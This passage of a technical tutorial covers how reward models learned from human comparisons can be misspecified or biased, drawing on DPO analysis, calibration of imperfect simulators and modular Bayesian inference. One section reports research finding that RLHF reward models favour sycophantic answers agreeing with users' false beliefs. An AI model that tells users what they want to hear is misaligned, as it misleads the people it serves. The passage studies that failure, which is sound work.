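Even when the analyst models the rater correctly, the fitted model may be unable to express the true reward. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability during training, multiplied by a constant, as the answer's reward, so it can represent only rewards that correspond to some setting of the language model's parameters. Gopalan and colleagues argue that this excludes most possible rewards, because a model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers.

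They prove that DPO finds the representable reward whose predicted choices have the smallest divergence from the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. This reward is a pseudo-true value, and it depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Their example has three answers worth 1, 2 and 0 and a model with one adjustable parameter, which raises the probability of the first answer while lowering that of the second. For small changes in the parameter, the model can represent only rewards that are multiples of (1, −1, 0).

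If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, the best fit is close to (1, −1, 0). The trained model then prefers the first answer to the second, although raters prefer the second to the first 73% of the time. Its average reward is also lower than before training. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit is about −0.43 times (1, −1, 0), and the second answer ranks highest. The raters in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited, so neither bias nor noise causes the wrong ranking.

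*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies raters' tendency to favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, a bias much like the one for length. It measures this bias by the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry form, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this measure is positive. The learned reward then contains the full bias, as the length weight does.

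If the choices don't fit that form, the sign can flip. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting answers in which the measure is +0.32 but the fitted reward scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. The preferences in this case are circular, because raters usually prefer the second agreeing answer to the second correcting answer, the second correcting answer to the first, and the first correcting answer to the second agreeing answer. No set of scores can reproduce this, so with enough data a test of fit would reveal the problem.

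The reversal occurs because the Bradley-Terry fit depends on the number of wins, and agreeing answers win only 48% of the mixed comparisons. The average log-odds are positive because of one pair, in which the agreeing answer beats the correcting answer 98% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive measure guarantees a reward for agreement if it is large enough compared with the model's average error in predicting the mixed comparisons. If all the real and predicted probabilities are between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, a measure above 0.11 is enough. In the constructed case, the average error is about 17 percentage points and some probabilities are extreme, so the guarantee requires a measure above 8.8.

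They also examined three public reward models, using prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Part of the difference may reflect style, because they used different instructions to generate the two groups. But the scores did predict the effect of selecting answers by reward. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt, generating more answers increased agreement with the user's error on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

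## Add a discrepancy term to the choice model

In the fits so far, the raters' bias ended up in the length weight because the model had no other term for it. Kennedy and O'Hagan address this problem in simulators by adding a discrepancy term and estimating it together with the parameters. In calibration, this reliably improves predictions within the range of the data but often leaves the parameters wrong. A small example from that literature shows why, and the same thing happens with rewards.

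### A machine with a known efficiency

A machine turns effort x into work. Without friction it would produce θx, where θ is its efficiency, and the true efficiency is 0.65. Friction takes a larger share as effort increases, so the real output is:

work(x) = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The simulator ignores friction and predicts θx. Efficiency still has a definite meaning for the real machine: it is the rate at which effort becomes work when the effort is very small. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied this machine in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the posterior mean and standard deviation of θ when the analyst fits the simulator without a discrepancy term:

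| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, the true efficiency is 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The one good estimate, 0.656, is good only by luck, because more data in the same range lower it towards 0.605.

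Wrong parameters can also lead to bad predictions outside the range of the data. O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. An analyst who fits a slightly wrong formula to 91 temperatures from the first unit of time predicts a peak of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy δ(x) to the machine's simulator and gave it the usual prior, a zero-mean Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves that are as likely to be above zero as below it. The posterior for θ became much wider but still missed the true value. More data no longer made the posterior worse, but didn't make it more precise either.

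This happens because any efficiency θ can fit perfectly if the discrepancy is δ(x) = work(x) − θx. More measurements improve predictions within their range by revealing the output curve there, but even unlimited measurements would not show how to divide the curve into θx and δ(x), so the division depends on the prior. For efforts up to 4, an efficiency of 0.565 requires a discrepancy that stays between −0.09 and +0.06, while the true efficiency requires one that falls steadily to −0.43. A prior centred on zero favours small discrepancies on both sides of zero, so it favours 0.565 over the true efficiency.

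Better prior information changes this. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at x = 0, and to be decreasing at 0.5 and 1.5, as expected from friction. They recovered the true efficiency only with realistic constraints of this kind. The condition on the slope at zero matters most because, if the discrepancy has no slope there, the efficiency must equal the slope of the real output at zero, which can be estimated from measurements at low effort.

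Even the true efficiency doesn't guarantee good extrapolation. At an effort of 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units of work. The simulator predicts 3.4 with the biased efficiency of 0.565 and 3.9 with the true one, because the biased value makes up for some of the friction. To predict well at high effort, an engineer also has to know how friction behaves there, which O'Hagan describes as seriously challenging.

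### The choices determine only a sum

The corresponding model for choices is:

log-odds of choosing A = difference in reward + discrepancy

In the running example, let the discrepancy be b × Δlength, where b is the unknown bias. The log-odds in the length comparisons are then (w₂ + b) × Δlength. The 200 choices give an estimate of 0.80 for w₂ + b, with a standard error of 0.15, and contain no other information about w₂ or b.

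This problem also arises with the machine, but it does more damage here. An engineer can predict the machine's output from the sum of simulator and discrepancy, which the data determine. The corresponding sum for raters predicts what biased people would choose, but a developer who wants to give people what they value needs the reward without the discrepancy.

The priors determine how the analyst divides the 0.8. Suppose that the length weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the bias has one with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. With s for the standard error of the sum, the posterior for the length weight is approximately:

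mean = 0.8 × 4 / (4 + τ² + s²)

variance = 4 × (τ² + s²) / (4 + τ² + s²)

More comparisons reduce s but not τ.

| Prior deviation of the bias (τ) | Length weight after 200 comparisons | After unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discrepancy term) | 0.80 (0.15) | 0.80 (0) |
| 0.1 | 0.79 (0.18) | 0.80 (0.10) |
| 1 | 0.64 (0.90) | 0.64 (0.89) |
| 2 | 0.40 (1.42) | 0.40 (1.41) |

With τ = 1, the posterior is wide and the true weight of 0 is well inside it. Its standard deviation never falls below 0.89, however many comparisons the developer pays for. With τ = 0.1, the analyst is confidently wrong despite the discrepancy term, by more than four standard deviations after 200 comparisons and by eight after unlimited ones. The choices barely help the analyst decide between these two values, since they are only about 10% more probable under τ = 0.1, which leads to the wrong conclusion.

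The difference affects decisions. The answer from the earlier example, which is one unit longer and half a unit less accurate, has a true value 0.5 below the original's. With τ = 0.1, the analyst is 93% sure that it is an improvement. With τ = 1, the probability is 56%, so the developer can at least see that the data don't establish whether the answer is better.

However, the wide prior can make a correct estimate much less precise. The example puts the discrepancy on length because its author knows the bias is there. A real analyst doesn't know this and would have to allow for a bias on every feature. The ordinary fit correctly estimates the accuracy weight as 1.0, with a standard error of 0.16. Allowing for a bias on every feature with τ = 1 changes the estimate to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

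Knowing something about the discrepancy helps, as it did with the machine. An analyst who is sure that raters never favour the shorter answer can rule out negative values of b. With τ = 1 and unlimited data, this moves the estimate of the length weight from 0.64 to 0.03 and reduces its standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.57. The new estimate is close to the truth partly by luck, because the average bias under the restricted prior is 0.8.

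Knowing the shape of the bias can help even more. Suppose again that raters add a fixed 0.8 for the longer answer, however much longer it is, and that the analyst knows the bias has this form but not its size. Increasing the length difference from one unit to two then adds the length weight, w₂, to the log-odds and leaves the bias unchanged. With 100 pairs at each difference, the analyst would estimate w₂ as 0 with a standard error of 0.31. If the bias instead grows in proportion to length, as in the running example, it has the same shape as a preference for length, and no choice of lengths can separate the two.

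### Redefining the parameter as the best fit

Some statisticians avoid the problem by changing what they estimate. In *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, Tuo and Wu analysed a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method and found that its estimates converge to a value that depends on the prior for the discrepancy. Overstall and McGree (2022) point out in *General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* that this dependence does not diminish as the number of observations grows. The method's predictions can still be good.

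Tuo and Wu therefore proposed a target that doesn't involve a prior. In *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015), they define the purpose of calibration as finding the parameter value that brings the simulator closest to reality, measured by the squared gap over the whole range of conditions:

θ* = the value of θ that minimises ∫ [reality(x) − simulator(x, θ)]² dx

This method, called L₂ calibration, has a target that is unique under mild conditions, and its estimates converge to that target as data accumulate. If an experimenter spreads measurements evenly over the range, ordinary least squares converges to the same value, although L₂ calibration needs fewer measurements for the same precision.

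The bottom row of the machine's table therefore also gives its L₂ targets, which are 0.605, 0.565 and 0.529 for the three ranges. The machine has one efficiency but a different best-fitting parameter for each range of effort. The target also depends on how the analyst measures closeness. *Sobolev Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models* (2024) argues for a measure that accounts for the curve's shape as well as its height. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, gives an example in which the best slope for a straight-line simulator is about 3.6 if only heights count and about 3.2 if slopes count too.

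Plumlee uses the L₂ target to repair the Bayesian method. At the best-fitting value, a small change in θ cannot reduce the squared gap, so the derivative of the integral is zero:

∫ [rate at which the simulator's output changes with θ] × δ(x) dx = 0

This means the discrepancy is orthogonal to the simulator's gradient, so no small change in θ could have produced any part of it. Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior allows discrepancies that violate this condition, which makes the posterior wider than necessary. Plumlee's prior is a Gaussian process that allows only orthogonal discrepancies.

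For the machine, the simulator's output changes with θ at a rate of x, so the condition is ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0. The real discrepancy, the loss to friction, is negative at every positive effort, so this integral is negative. The orthogonal prior therefore rules out the true discrepancy before the analyst sees any data. In Plumlee's example, a ball falls through air under a gravity of 10 with an initial downward speed of 1. During the first second, a simulator without air resistance fits better with a gravity of 6 and a speed of 1.5 than with the true values. Plumlee accepts this and treats the parameter as a product of the real system, the simulator and the chosen measure of fit, whether or not it has a physical meaning.

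Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is already a kind of best-fit calibration. The pseudo-true value corresponds to the L₂ target, but it minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of the squared gap. Adding an orthogonal discrepancy doesn't help in the running example. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to the length weight is Δlength, and the discrepancy is b × Δlength. These are orthogonal only if b is zero, so the method assigns the whole 0.8 to the reward. The resulting estimate is unique and, with enough data, precise, but it is the same wrong estimate that the ordinary fit gives.

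With a fixed bonus of 0.8 for the longer answer, the method would estimate some discrepancy, but not the correct one. If half the pairs differ by one unit of length and half by two, the best-fitting weight on length is 0.48 on the log-odds scale. The remaining discrepancy is +0.32 for the one-unit pairs and −0.16 for the two-unit pairs. The length term and the discrepancy add up to 0.8 for both kinds of pair, so the model predicts the raters' choice probabilities exactly, even though its reward includes a preference for length that the raters don't have.

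Orthogonality works for biases that are unrelated to the features of the reward. Suppose raters favour whichever answer they see first, and the developer shows the answers in random order. The bias then favours the longer answer as often as the shorter one, so it is orthogonal to length and the method separates it correctly. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) states a similar condition for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, whose estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true physical values only if there is no discrepancy, or if the discrepancy averages zero over the conditions and is independent of the parameters. Randomising the order achieves this for position. A developer can't randomise length this way, because length is one of the features whose value they want to know.

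Woody and colleagues also define the parameter as the minimiser of a chosen loss, but they adjust the width of the posterior. They simulate the discrepancies that the analyst considers plausible and widen the intervals until these contain the target as often as they should. For the length weight, this would leave the estimate near 0.8, with an interval that reflects the biases the analyst had thought of. That interval would represent the uncertainty better than one based on sampling error alone. However, Woody and colleagues stress that every calibration method, including theirs, needs assumptions about the form of the discrepancy to estimate parameters accurately.

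### Fixing the average discrepancy in advance

Another approach keeps the physical parameter as the target and makes the necessary assumption explicit. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, divide the gap between reality and the simulator into two parts:

reality(x) − simulator(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x) × (θ − true θ)

The intrinsic discrepancy α(x) remains even when the analyst runs the simulator at the true parameter value. The parametric discrepancy, the last term, comes from running it at a wrong one. Li and Xiong prove that the true θ is identifiable if the analyst specifies the average of α(x) in advance and the average of β(x) isn't zero. They also show that the analyst has to specify the average of α(x), because a different average would lead to a different θ that fits equally well. With several parameters, the analyst has to specify one such average for each.

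When there is no prior information, Li and Xiong suggest an average discrepancy of zero. For the machine, with efforts from 0 to 4, this gives an efficiency of 0.575, slightly better than the L₂ target but well short of 0.65. To get the right answer, the analyst would have to know that friction reduces the machine's work by 0.15 units on average. Li and Xiong also suggest setting the average to zero only over conditions where the simulator is known to be nearly right. This works better here, giving 0.639 with efforts from 0 to 0.5. It resembles Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's constraint at zero effort and relies on the same knowledge about friction.

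In a later Bayesian extension of the method, Li and Xiong add a third term for discrepancies that don't change in proportion to the error in θ. In their simplest test, reality is a straight line with a slope of 2.5 plus a sine curve, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 11 measurements, the typical error in the slope was 0.49 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, 0.79 for L₂ calibration, 0.06 for the 2022 method and 0.01 for the extension.

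The last figure is too accurate to have come from the measurements alone, because an analyst who knew the sine curve exactly and had only the slope left to estimate would typically be wrong by 0.05. In all the simulated examples, the true value is exactly in the middle of the range that the prior allows, so an estimate that hardly moved from the middle would look extremely accurate.

Li and Xiong also varied the assumed average of α(x) and found that the extension's estimates stayed close to the true value of 2, which they interpret as robustness. But their identifiability theorem depends on this average. In that example, the only parameter value that satisfies their assumptions exactly is 1.82 if the analyst sets the integral of α(x) to 0, and 1.32 if the analyst sets it to 1. Something else must therefore be keeping the estimates near 2, perhaps the other priors or the starting point of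 the sampling. Repeating the tests with true values away from the middle would show whether this is the problem.

The industrial application is more informative, because there the researchers could compare predictions with measurements. They calibrated a model of mirrors for chip-making machines on samples heated to at most 400 degrees, then predicted how well hotter samples would reflect light. (The data came from a company, which had them altered for confidentiality.)

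| Method | Typical prediction error | Share of results inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 98% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy (Plumlee) | 0.023 | 60% |
| A Bayesian form of L₂ calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Extended discrepancy decomposition | 0.011 | 100% |

Plumlee's method and the Bayesian form of L₂ calibration gave concentrated posteriors for the parameters but were overconfident outside the range of the data. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method gave very flat posteriors, and its intervals were not overconfident there. Li and Xiong rightly conclude that concentration alone can't establish that the parameters are right, even for their own concentrated posterior.

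If answer A is the longer one in every length comparison and the analyst assumes an average discrepancy of c, discrepancy decomposition gives an estimated length weight of 0.8 − c. The default of c = 0 gives 0.8 again, and the correct weight requires c = 0.8, which is the bias itself. So the analyst can't use the method to find the bias, but can use it to identify which number has to come from elsewhere.

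### When the whole choice model is unknown

In all these methods, the analyst starts with a choice model and corrects it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals if the analyst knows nothing about how a person turns values into actions. They call this process the planner, and it includes all the person's skills and biases. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. In their setup, the analyst knows the complete policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

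Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof pairs any reward with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Since no reward can be ruled out, whatever a machine does to try to help, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

Results of this kind usually disappear once one prefers simple explanations, and a planner that ignores its input seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain the policy also generate it, because one only has to apply the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. An explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the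 policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

- The person values nothing, and the planner always returns the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

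Any sensible explanation also has an almost equally simple opposite, in which the reward's sign is reversed and the planner reverses it back before acting. In the running example, people who value accuracy at 1 and choose by the Bradley-Terry rule behave exactly like people who value it at −1 and choose by the same rule with the sign reversed.

The proofs need a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages but not in every conceivable one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, and change their minds, about what counts as irrational. Counting a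 program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

A preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer in the running example even without such an exotic planner. An analyst who prefers the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well will leave out the bias term and conclude that raters value length at 0.8.

### How this compares with calibration

The theorem shows that every reward can be paired with a planner that reproduces the person's behaviour, just as every efficiency can be paired with a discrepancy that reproduces the machine's output. Unlimited data wouldn't determine the reward or the efficiency. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst can predict the person perfectly.

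But calibration starts from a simulator based on physics, and a good simulator should need only a small correction. A simple correction can still be large. A gravity of −9.8 with a discrepancy that turns the ball around is easy to write down, but the discrepancy would have to be enormous, so any reasonable prior rejects it. An analyst who trusts the Bradley-Terry model to within 0.2 on the log-odds scale can likewise conclude that the weight on length is between 0.6 and 1.0 and the weight on accuracy is between 0.8 and 1.2. This rules out the reversed reward and all three absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes an unrestricted planner, so it doesn't apply to this analyst. But the analyst's interval for length is wrong, because the real correction is 0.8.

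Calibrators can also look for conditions in which the discrepancy vanishes. They can run the machine at low effort, or drop the ball in a vacuum, where they know in advance from physics that friction or air resistance will be negligible. With people, observing the same person in more environments doesn't separate planner from reward, because for any reward there is a planner that fits the person's behaviour in all of them. One could watch people make easy decisions with plenty of time and treat those choices as free of bias. That may well be reasonable, but it assumes that people choose well under such conditions, which their behaviour alone can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and compare their result to Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

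Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring people's values may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

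One of their suggestions is to look at how a person makes a decision. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only a very unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same action. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. To see this, we would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

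How much the analyst must assume about raters depends on the question. Suppose the analyst assumes only that, when two answers differ in a single feature, raters choose the better one more than half the time. This rules out the reversed reward and correctly implies that accuracy is good. But it also implies that length is good, because raters choose the longer answer 69% of the time. Assuming that people are roughly sensible therefore excludes absurd explanations but doesn't correct for ordinary biases.

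When the reward is a weighted sum and any feature could be subject to bias, Li and Xiong's theorem suggests that one assumption for each weight would be enough. In the running example, the analyst could assume that raters have no bias about accuracy and that length has no value in itself. The analyst can then estimate from the 400 comparisons that accuracy is worth 1.0 and the bias towards length is 0.8, with the same standard errors as in the ordinary fit. Many people would accept both assumptions. But if the second is wrong and some readers do want longer answers, the analyst will mistake their preference for a bias with the same confidence, and could not discover the mistake from these comparisons.

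## Estimate the rater's bias separately from the reward

Some readers want longer answers to some questions, so the 0.8 may include reward as well as bias. To separate them, the developer could first measure the bias on tasks where they know extra length is worthless, for example when one answer to an arithmetic problem repeats the other and adds a paragraph of filler. The developer could then hold the bias fixed and estimate the length weight from the ordinary comparisons. This is a form of modular inference, in which an analyst estimates parts of a model separately so that a suspect part can't distort the others.

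### A large suspect dataset and a small sound one

*Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models* (Bayarri, Berger and Liu, 2009) addresses the concern that Bayes' rule can give suspect information too much influence over the rest of an analysis. In one of its examples, an analyst has a few sound measurements and many that may be biased. *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) simulates this example with 100 sound measurements of a quantity θ₁, whose true value is 0, and 1,000 measurements centred on θ₁ + θ₂, where the bias θ₂ is really 1. All the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The analyst gives θ₁ a standard normal prior but expects little bias, so the prior for θ₂ has mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1.

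The full posterior uses both datasets to estimate both parameters:

full posterior = p(θ₁ | sound data, suspect data) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, suspect data)

The first factor is proportional to p(θ₁ | sound data) × p(suspect data | θ₁). Statisticians call the second of these terms the feedback, because through it the suspect data affect the estimate of θ₁. The cut posterior leaves it out:

cut posterior = p(θ₁ | sound data) × p(θ₂ | θ₁, suspect data)

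The suspect data still inform θ₂, and the uncertainty about θ₁ still carries over to θ₂. In the simulation, the sound measurements averaged 0.06 and the suspect ones 1.04, which gives these means and standard deviations:

| Posterior | θ₁ (true value 0) | θ₂ (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.52 (0.07) | 0.47 (0.07) |
| Cut | 0.06 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.10) |

Both full estimates are about seven standard deviations from the truth. The two averages differ by almost 1. The prior makes a bias that large very improbable, so θ₁ shifts in the full posterior to account for about half of the difference. The 1,000 suspect measurements influence θ₁ as much as 91 sound ones would.

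The error here comes more from the overconfident prior than from the size of the suspect dataset. With this prior, even a million suspect measurements would carry only as much weight as 100 sound ones. If the prior standard deviation for the bias were 1, the full posterior estimate of θ₁ would be 0.07, almost the same as the cut estimate. Cutting the feedback therefore protects θ₁ from a bad prior on the bias, but that prior still affects the estimate of the bias itself, θ₂, which is why the cut estimate of θ₂ is 0.89 rather than 0.98.

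### When the cut helps and when it wastes data

If the whole model is right, the full posterior makes the best use of the data and the cut discards information. If the real bias had been 0.1, which the prior allows for, the typical error in θ₁ would have been about 0.07 with the full posterior and 0.10 with the cut.

Jacob and colleagues suggest choosing between the posteriors by how well they predict. They score each posterior by the total log-probability it gives to a dataset, taking the observations one at a time. For the sound measurements, the posterior based on those alone scored −144.5 and the full posterior −165.0, so the sound data were about 800 million times as probable under the first. Even the prior, which uses no data, scored better than the full posterior, at −151.4. For the suspect measurements, the full posterior scored better, at −1,423 against −1,443 for the cut posterior,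 because θ₁ can shift to fit those measurements under the full posterior.

The same reversal appears in two of their other examples. In one, the analyst estimates how common a virus is in 13 countries, then relates these rates to cancer cases with a formula that may be wrong. Cutting the feedback gave better predictions of the infection data and worse predictions of the cancer data. In the other, a simulated study of 1,000 people, the treatment had no effect on the outcome. The cut posterior put the effect close to zero. The full posterior shifted it towards negative values but predicted the outcomes slightly better.

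This isn't always true, since a cut posterior can also predict the second dataset better. But in reward learning the ordinary comparisons are the suspect data, so a developer who picked the method that best predicts them could easily get the worse parameters. For estimating parameters, Jacob and colleagues recommend first choosing the posterior for θ₁ that best predicts the trusted data, then keeping it while choosing the rest.

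An analyst can also allow part of the feedback. In semi-modular inference, a learning rate η between 0 and 1 sets how much the suspect data may influence θ₁. One way to do this is to raise their likelihood to the power η in the feedback term, so that 0 gives the cut posterior and 1 the full one. In the example of the biased measurements, the results are:

| Learning rate η | θ₁ (true value 0) |
|---|---|
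| 0 | 0.06 (0.10) |
| 0.01 | 0.14 (0.10) |
| 0.1 | 0.38 (0.08) |
| 1 | 0.52 (0.07) |

Giving the suspect data a tenth of their normal weight removes less than a third of the error, because 1,000 measurements at that weight still count as much as 100 at full weight. An intermediate weight is more useful when the suspect data are only slightly wrong.

In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) choose the learning rate with held-out data, because an analyst can't estimate it properly by giving it a prior and fitting it with the other parameters. They offer one criterion for prediction and another for estimation. The estimation criterion favours a posterior that covers the held-out data's pseudo-true value, which may differ from the true value. If the held-out choices come from the same biased raters, neither criterion can reveal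 the bias.

### Three procedures called modular

In calibration, "modular" can refer to three different procedures, and only one of them is a cut in the sense above.

The most common form of modular analysis is a computational shortcut. The emulator and the discrepancy each have settings, such as how quickly their curves can change. A fully Bayesian analysis estimates these settings together with the physical parameters, whereas the modular version estimates the settings first and then treats them as exact. Wu and colleagues note that this usually gives similar results to the full analysis, although it ignores the uncertainty in the settings. The shortcut offers little protection against a wrong model, because the same measurements still determine both the parameters and the discrepancy.

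Cutting feedback, by contrast, restricts which data can influence each parameter. Drug researchers use it when they trust their model of how the body processes a drug more than their model of what the drug does to the body.

Wu and colleagues used the third procedure for the reactor. They divide the tests into a calibration set and a validation set, using an algorithm that picks calibration tests from the gaps in the range of conditions. They run the simulator under the validation conditions with every parameter at its nominal value (the best guess before calibration) or its prior mean. They subtract these predictions from the measurements and fit a smooth curve to the differences. Their estimate of the discrepancy is the value of this curve under the calibration conditions. They keep that estimate fixed while calibrating the parameters on the calibration set.

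The procedure needs no prior for the discrepancy, but it treats the nominal values as if they were true. Suppose that a ball falls in a vacuum, so the simulator is perfect, and that the analyst's nominal value for g is 9.0 instead of 9.8. For a drop of four metres, the simulator predicts 0.943 seconds and the real fall takes 0.904. The analyst records a discrepancy of −0.039 seconds, although the true discrepancy is zero. In the calibration step, the analyst then looks for the g that satisfies:

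√(2 × 4 / g) − 0.039 = 0.904

The solution is 9.0, the value the analyst started with. Every height gives the same solution, because the estimated discrepancy is the correction that makes the nominal value fit. If the analyst has measured this supposed discrepancy precisely, 63 calibration drops with the earlier stopwatch give a standard deviation of about 0.24. The true value is then more than three standard deviations away, and further drops only narrow the posterior around 9.0.

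In a real application, smoothing and noise weaken this pull towards the nominal values. It may still have affected the reactor results, where the natural nominal value of each factor is 1. The estimates of P1008, P1022 and P1029 were all closer to 1 with the discrepancy term than without it. A correct discrepancy would also move them closer to 1 if the original formulas are good, so this doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong. The last step of the procedure can't show whether they are wrong either, because it tests the calibrated simulator on the same validation tests that were used to estimate the discrepancy.

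The procedure would just return the developer's guess if applied to the raters. If the developer guesses a length weight of 0.5, the procedure treats the remaining 0.3 as bias, then estimates a length weight of 0.5 from the next batch of comparisons on the same tasks. The procedure works only if the nominal value is right under the conditions where the discrepancy is measured, so the developer needs tasks where they know how much length is worth.

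### Learn the bias where the answer is known

Suppose the developer shows raters 100 pairs of answers to verified tasks. The two answers in each pair are identical except for padding that makes one a unit longer. The difference in reward is therefore zero, and the log-odds of choosing the padded answer equal the bias, b. In the ordinary comparisons, the log-odds equal w₂ + b, where w₂ is the length weight. If the paired answers also differed in correctness, the developer would know which one was better but not by how many units of the rater's noise.

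If 69 of the 100 raters choose the padded answer, the estimated bias is log(69/31) = 0.80, with a standard error of 0.22. The 200 ordinary comparisons put w₂ + b at 0.80, with a standard error of 0.15. Subtracting gives:

estimated length weight = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0

standard error = √(0.216² + 0.153²) = 0.26

The estimate is now correct but less precise than the wrong one. The answer that is one unit longer but half a unit less accurate now gets its true score of −0.5 instead of +0.3, with about a 4% chance that it is an improvement. Adding ordinary comparisons alone can't bring the standard error of the length weight below 0.22, because the uncertainty about the bias remains.

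If a developer ignored that uncertainty by subtracting exactly 0.80 and counting only the error from the ordinary comparisons, the reported standard error would be 0.15. Over many repetitions, the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true weight only about 74% of the time. The cut posterior avoids this by repeating the second step for many plausible values of the bias.

In this calculation, the bias replaces θ₁ because the trusted data now measure the bias and the suspect data contain the reward. The ordinary comparisons reveal only the sum of the length weight and the bias, so with a flat prior on the length weight, they can't move the estimate of the bias. Cutting the feedback therefore leaves the posterior unchanged, and the improvement comes entirely from the verified tasks.

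The cut becomes important when the developer has a firm but wrong belief about the reward. Suppose that on the ordinary tasks readers really value length at 1.0, so that the sum is 1.8, and that the developer's prior for the length weight is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 2,000 ordinary comparisons, the results are approximately:

| Posterior | Bias (true value 0.8) | Length weight (true value 1.0) |
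|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.57 (0.10) | 0.16 (0.09) |
| Cut | 0.80 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.16) |

The full posterior attributes most of the readers' preference to bias. The cut posterior keeps the bias at the value measured on the verified tasks, though the prior still pulls the estimated length weight below its true value.

### The bias has to transfer

The subtraction assumes that raters are as biased on the verified tasks as on the ordinary ones. Jacob and colleagues warn more generally that when the same symbol appears in two parts of a model, treating it as the same quantity in both is an extra assumption, which the analyst should question.

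The bias could plausibly be smaller on the verified tasks than on the ordinary ones, because length may influence raters most when they can't judge quality directly, and anyone can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. Suppose the bias is 0.4 on the verified tasks and 0.8 on the ordinary ones. The estimated length weight then converges to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, although the true weight is 0. With the original numbers of comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.90, which still includes the true weight. With ten times as many comparisons of both kinds, the interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56 and excludes it.

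The developer has replaced an assumption about the rater with an assumption about transfer between tasks. The new assumption is often easier to defend, and an imperfect correction can still be useful. With a length weight of 0.4, the answer that is longer but half a unit less accurate scores −0.1, so the developer rightly rejects it. But if it were only 0.3 units less accurate, it would score +0.1 and the developer would wrongly accept it. The developer couldn't detect this mistake from either dataset, because the model fits both perfectly.

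Verified tasks also can't supply the missing information about privacy. The weight on privacy stays at its prior with or without a cut. Measuring how strongly raters overreact to mentions of privacy wouldn't change this, because the developer would have an estimate of the bias but no choices to correct with it.

### Learning the whole decision process

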